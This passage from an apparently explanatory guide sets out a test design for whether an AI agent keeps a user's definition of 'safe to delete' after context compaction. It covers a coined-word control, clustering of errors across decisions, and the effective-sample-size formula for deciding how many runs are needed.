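The rise from 22 to 37 after restoring the definition suggests that the agent could still apply it and mainly lacked the text. By the same calculation, such a one-sided change has a probability of at most about 1 in 670. But restoring a definition also puts it near the end of the context, where it may have more effect. To separate this effect from that of supplying missing text, the tester can add the definition to another copy that still has the full history. If that copy also improves, for example from 34 to 38, part of the gain comes from repetition.

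#### The coined-word control

The tester then repeats the test under the same three conditions, with "velk" in place of "safe to delete". This substitution has the same purpose as the bland control words in the study that defined "doctor" as "forest".

If the "velk" agent's accuracy holds steady during the long task while the other agent's falls, the ordinary meaning of "safe to delete" is probably the cause. If both fall equally, the cause is more likely the length of the task or the agents' own earlier verdicts. After compaction, comparing the two also shows whether a missing definition is easier to notice when the word is strange. An agent that notices may ask the user what the word means, so the tester should count questions separately from right and wrong decisions.

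The control isn't perfect. The agent still knows it is clearing out a store, so "old_draft_2" may look like something to delete no matter what the user calls the category. Any single coined word may also have its own associations, so it is better to use several.

#### Why one run isn't enough

All these calculations treat the 40 decisions as independent, but errors would cluster because one summary guides every decision in the third probe. Hossain and colleagues, who studied 80 people making 12 decisions each, similarly warn that treating all 960 decisions as independent would overstate the precision of the results.

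If $\rho$ is the correlation between decisions in the same run, $n$ decisions carry about as much information about an agent's average performance as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the 40 files are worth only about 4.5 independent decisions. The invented results would then be good evidence that this particular summary caused trouble, but poor evidence about how often compaction does so. For that, the tester needs many complete runs, each with its own summary. Even 20 runs without a single failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of about one run in seven.
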